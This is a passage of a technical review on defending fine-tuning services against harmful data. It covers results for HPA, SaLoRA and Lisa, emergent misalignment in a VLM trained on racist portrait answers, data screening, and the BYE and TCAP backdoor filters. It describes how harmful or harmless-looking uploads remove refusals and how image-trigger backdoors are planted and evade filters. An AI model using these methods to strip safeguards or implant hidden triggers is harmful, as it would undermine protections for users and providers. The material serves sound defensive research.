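HPA may have done better than Safe Delta because of how it chooses weights. A harmful example changes the weights through inputs that are active on harmful requests, so HPA should give high safety scores to the columns that the example affects most and restore their old values. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

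Task scores did not reveal the harmful examples. The average was about a point higher than after fine-tuning on harmless data, both without a defense and with HPA. On TextVQA, the last task, HPA's accuracy was 4.5 points below the undefended model's, about the same loss as with harmless data.

### What a single low fraction leaves open

A customer who wants to remove the model's refusals can upload far more than ten harmful examples. HPA resets a fixed share of the columns in each layer, so if 1,000 harmful examples damaged more columns than that, some of the damage would remain.

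Training on the tasks in sequence may also have helped. HPA repaired the model after each round, so it never had to undo the effect of more than about 13 harmful examples at once. If a customer put all 63 into one upload, HPA would have to undo their combined effect in a single repair.

All the results come from one VLM, with a single figure for each method and no error range. The paper also does not describe the harmful examples. If they resembled VLGuard, they also resembled two of the safety tests and HPA's calibration set, and different examples might have been harder to undo. No one chose the examples to defeat a particular defense, but a determined customer could study a published defense before preparing an upload. The 7.22 percent figure is therefore better read as an estimate for accidental contamination than as a limit on what a hostile customer could achieve.

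### Higher fractions in text-only models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested SaLoRA with a fraction of harmful examples 50 times as high. SaLoRA keeps fine-tuning from changing each layer's output along directions associated with refusals. The researchers trained two small text-only models on 5,000 examples, 250 of which (5 percent) were harmful requests with compliant answers. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests the models refused.

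| Model | Training data | Attack success, ordinary LoRA | Attack success, SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% harmful | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | Harmless | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5% harmful | 94% | 88% |

SaLoRA prevented only 12 successful attacks out of 100 on one model and 6 on the other. Its developers, Li and colleagues, had reported good results for harmless data. The harmless-data rows here neither support nor contradict those results, because ordinary LoRA did no damage worth preventing. Before training, the Llama model had complied with 18 percent of the requests.

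SaLoRA's design helps explain the poor result. With 32 of the 4,096 directions in a layer of Llama 2 7B protected, training could still change the layer's output along more than 99 percent of them. Some of those changes could make the model comply with harmful requests, and training on 250 harmful examples favors such changes much more than training on harmless data does.

The same study tested Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the task and restoring safety. With 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000, Lisa reduced the share of harmful outputs from 89.0 to 78.5 percent on the Llama model and from 90.0 to 77.5 percent on the Qwen model. Task accuracy was between 53 and 56 percent with or without Lisa. The task has only two possible answers, so neither model did much better than guessing. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether Lisa could protect a model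 that also learns its task.

Dark Experience Replay, which trains the model to reproduce its original responses to stored safety prompts, did much better in another study, keeping attack success at 4.8 percent when 30 percent of the data was harmful. It trains the model to refuse while the harmful examples train it to comply, whereas SaLoRA only limits the directions in which the weights can change. This difference may matter more with harmful data than with harmless data, although the two studies used different models, tasks and tests, and neither included images.

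### Harmful training on a narrow subject

Training on harmful data about one subject can also make a model behave harmfully on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known demonstration, language models trained only to write insecure code began to give malicious advice about everyday life.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open VLM. They built a dataset called Faces, with about 1,800 portrait photographs, each paired with a leading question about the person and a racist answer. Two larger models wrote the questions and answers. The researchers then trained Gemma with LoRA for one pass over 1,500 of these examples.

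The researchers tested the model on 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 general text prompts, none related to race. The model answered each one three times. Another VLM scored every answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of the three scores. These scores measure harmful answers to harmless questions, so they cannot be compared with attack success rates.

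Before training, the model scored 1.37 on the image questions. After LoRA training at rank 8, it scored 39.12 on the image questions but only 1.19 on the text prompts. At rank 128, the scores rose to 70.71 and 41.19. Doubling the rank to 256 raised the image score only slightly, to 71.38.

A higher rank gives LoRA more parameters to train, which helps it learn harmful answers as well as useful ones. Limiting the rank would reduce the damage, but the damage was still large at the lowest rank that Gulati and Raval tried. A provider that checked the rank-8 model with text alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

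The gap between the two tests does not isolate the effect of adding an image, because the tests used different questions. A fairer comparison would ask the same questions with and without images. The scores also mix harm with error. The judge had instructions to treat a misdescribed image as a possible sign of misalignment and to choose the higher range of scores when unsure. It gave a 95 to a response in which the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture. Some of the 70.71 may therefore reflect a model that no longer described images accurately. Text prompts cannot produce that error, so it may account for part of the gap.

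Gulati and Raval also trained rank-128 models on mixtures containing 10 to 100 percent harmful examples. They report a score of 39.12 at 10 percent and conclude that a small amount of harmful data is enough to do serious damage. But that score and its margin of error, 1.51, are identical to the rank-8 result, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. The general conclusion is still plausible given Wang and colleagues' results with a much lower fraction of harmful data.

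### How far later repair went

Gulati and Raval tried to repair the rank-128 model in two ways. They first trained it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject, assuming that a provider would not know what the harmful data was about. This lowered the image score from 70.71 to 40.79.

They also tried activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it answers and leaves the weights alone:

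h′ = h − αc

Here h is a hidden state at a chosen layer, c is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states at that layer, and α sets the strength. The best result was 50.36, at layer 20 with α = 1.7. At layer 25, α = 1.1 lowered the score to about 55, but α = 1.7 left it at 69.09, probably because the larger change made the answers incoherent. A provider would have to choose the layer and α carefully for each model.

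The original score was 1.37, so training on safe examples reversed about 43 percent of the damage and steering reversed about 29 percent. Neither result is good enough for a provider to deploy the model. The provider still has the original weights, so it could discard the fine-tuned ones and lose only what the model learned for the customer's task. Gulati and Raval did not test whether merging or resetting weights would have preserved the benefit of the useful examples in a mixed dataset.

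They did find that 10 directions accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the fine-tuned model's hidden states, and they take this as a sign that the harmful behavior occupies a small subspace. If so, removing a few directions might remove most of the behavior. However, the hidden states of ordinary models also often vary mainly along a few directions. Repeating the calculation on the original model would show how much of the pattern is related to harm.

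### Judging the image and text together

A provider can also screen the uploaded data before training and remove what looks harmful. For a VLM, this means judging each image together with its instruction and answer. Li and colleagues note in their survey of multimodal safety that signals which look benign separately can cause harmful behavior when a model combines them. For example, a photograph might show two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed, paired with the answer "Yes, pour both into the bucket." Separate image and text classifiers would miss the danger because the bottles look ordinary and the text reads like ordinary cleaning advice.

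Separate checks can also reject good data. An image classifier may flag a picture of a kitchen knife as a weapon even when the question asks how to sharpen it. A judge that receives the image, instruction and answer together can avoid both mistakes, but this requires running a capable VLM on every example.

Even a good screen makes many errors when harmful examples are rare. Imagine one that catches 90 percent of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a dataset of 10,000 with 10 harmful examples:

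| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 |

Only about one flagged example in twelve is harmful, so the flags are weak evidence that the customer had bad intentions. But the provider can drop all 109 flagged examples and train on the rest. The customer loses about 1 percent of the data, and the harmful fraction falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. Wang and colleagues did not test a fraction that low in their benchmark, but a single harmful example should do less damage than ten.

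Screening cannot stop every hostile upload, because some contain no harmful content. In one of Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, after training on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, Llama 3.2 3B refused 6 percent of harmful requests, down from 74 percent, and Qwen3 4B refused 22 percent, down from 100 percent. They point out that a content check is unlikely to flag such data before training. They recommend monitoring the training itself and limiting how closely the model can fit a few examples. For instance, a hosted service can refuse to run many passes over a tiny dataset.

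### Filtering backdoors by attention

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the image. To create a backdoor, a customer adds the trigger to some training images and pairs each one with the same unwanted answer.

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter for such examples called BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"). It uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. When a poisoned model receives an image with a trigger, its attention tends to concentrate on the trigger and neglect the rest of the image.

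The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole upload, including any poisoned examples. It then runs every training example through this model and records how the first word of the answer distributes its attention over the image vectors. In each layer, BYE measures how spread out this attention is by its entropy:

H = −∑ aₜ log aₜ

Here aₜ is the share of attention on image vector t. If LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention evenly over all 576 vectors, the entropy would be log 576 = 6.36. The trigger in these experiments was a black square one-sixteenth as wide as the image, which covers four of the 576 squares when it is centered in a square picture. If all the attention were split evenly among those four, the entropy would be log 4 = 1.39.

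Not every layer separates the two kinds of example. BYE therefore fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and keeps the layer only if the curves are far enough apart:

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2

The numerator is the distance between the two averages, and the denominator combines their spreads. With averages of 5.5 and 3.5 and a spread of 0.5 each, the result is 2 / 0.71 = 2.8, so BYE would keep the layer. BYE then averages each example's entropy over the layers it has kept, divides the examples into two groups, and discards the group with the lower entropy. The provider then trains the original model again on the remaining examples. This method needs no clean data for comparison, but the provider must train the model twice.

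Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 7B and InternVL2.5-8B with four visual datasets, poisoning 10 percent of each. Every poisoned example had the same phrase as its answer. After ordinary training on ScienceQA, LLaVA gave this phrase for 97.3 percent of test images with the trigger. With BYE filtering the training data, it did so for 0.05 percent. Its accuracy on normal questions was 89.6 percent with filtering and 91.7 percent without. For InternVL on the same dataset, filtering reduced the rate of triggered answers from 97.1 to 9.0 percent.

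The filter found 94.7 percent of the poisoned ScienceQA examples for LLaVA, and the roughly 33 left in the training data were not enough to create the backdoor. Missed examples may do more damage with other kinds of harmful data, because the filtered training set also had more than 5,500 clean examples with normal answers to such questions. A dataset of a few harmful requests with compliant answers has no counterexamples unless the provider adds refusals.

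BYE would probably not detect those harmful requests in any case. They contain no trigger, so nothing should concentrate the model's attention on one spot. Rong and colleagues measured whether a fixed phrase appeared, not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

### A less favorable test on newer models

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) retested BYE in *TCAP* and found that it often failed on newer VLMs. They also tried a faint trigger that covers the whole image, which leaves no single spot for the model's attention to concentrate on, so the entropy need not fall. Their filter, TCAP, measures how each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. The system instructions are the same in every example, so a head that gives them much more or less attention than usual is a sign of a trigger.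 TCAP selects the later-layer heads that separate the examples most clearly and combines their votes, giving more weight to the more reliable heads.

The table gives F1 scores on ScienceQA, again with 10 percent of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | BYE, small mark | BYE, whole image | TCAP, small mark | TCAP, whole image |
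|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 97.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.1 | 15.9 | 96.4 | 95.0 |

For the small mark, BYE's score on InternVL2.5 matches the one in the original paper. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged 99.9 percent of the poisoned examples, but only 14.5 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, if 1,000 examples in an upload of 10,000 were poisoned, BYE would discard about 5,900 of the 9,000 good ones.

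A filter that fails can do more harm than no filter. With the whole-image trigger, BYE discarded clean ScienceQA examples for LLaVA-NeXT and kept poisoned ones. The retrained model answered 0 percent of the normal questions correctly, compared with 89.2 percent without filtering. A provider should therefore check how much of an upload a filter flags for removal before training on the rest.

TCAP did much better, though its own developers made the comparison. Its F1 scores for three other kinds of image trigger on ScienceQA were between 82 and 99. Some backdoors partly survived filtering. Qwen3-VL, for example, still gave the target phrase for 15.6 percent of ScienceQA images with the whole-image trigger. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed target phrase and a high share of poisoned data in all their tests. If only ten of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the abnormal group might be too small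 for either filter to separate from ordinary variation.

### Checks after training

OpenAI's image scan excludes pictures of people, so it would have removed the Faces photographs regardless of the racist answers. It would not remove a harmful answer attached to a picture of bottles. If OpenAI's safety test after training includes images, it should detect a broad loss of refusals like the one in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Gulati and Raval's results suggest that the test should also include ordinary questions about ordinary pictures, because a model can give harmful answers to those too.

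A backdoor is harder to find this way because the provider does not know the trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 440 text examples, 20 of which contained a trigger phrase and taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The trained model complied with none of 50 harmful requests without the trigger, but with 82 percent when it was added. That rate rose to 88 percent after further training on 50 refusals. The same repair lowered Qwen3 4B's rate from 56 to 6 percent. Without the trigger, a provider would have measured 0 percent for both models before and after the repair.
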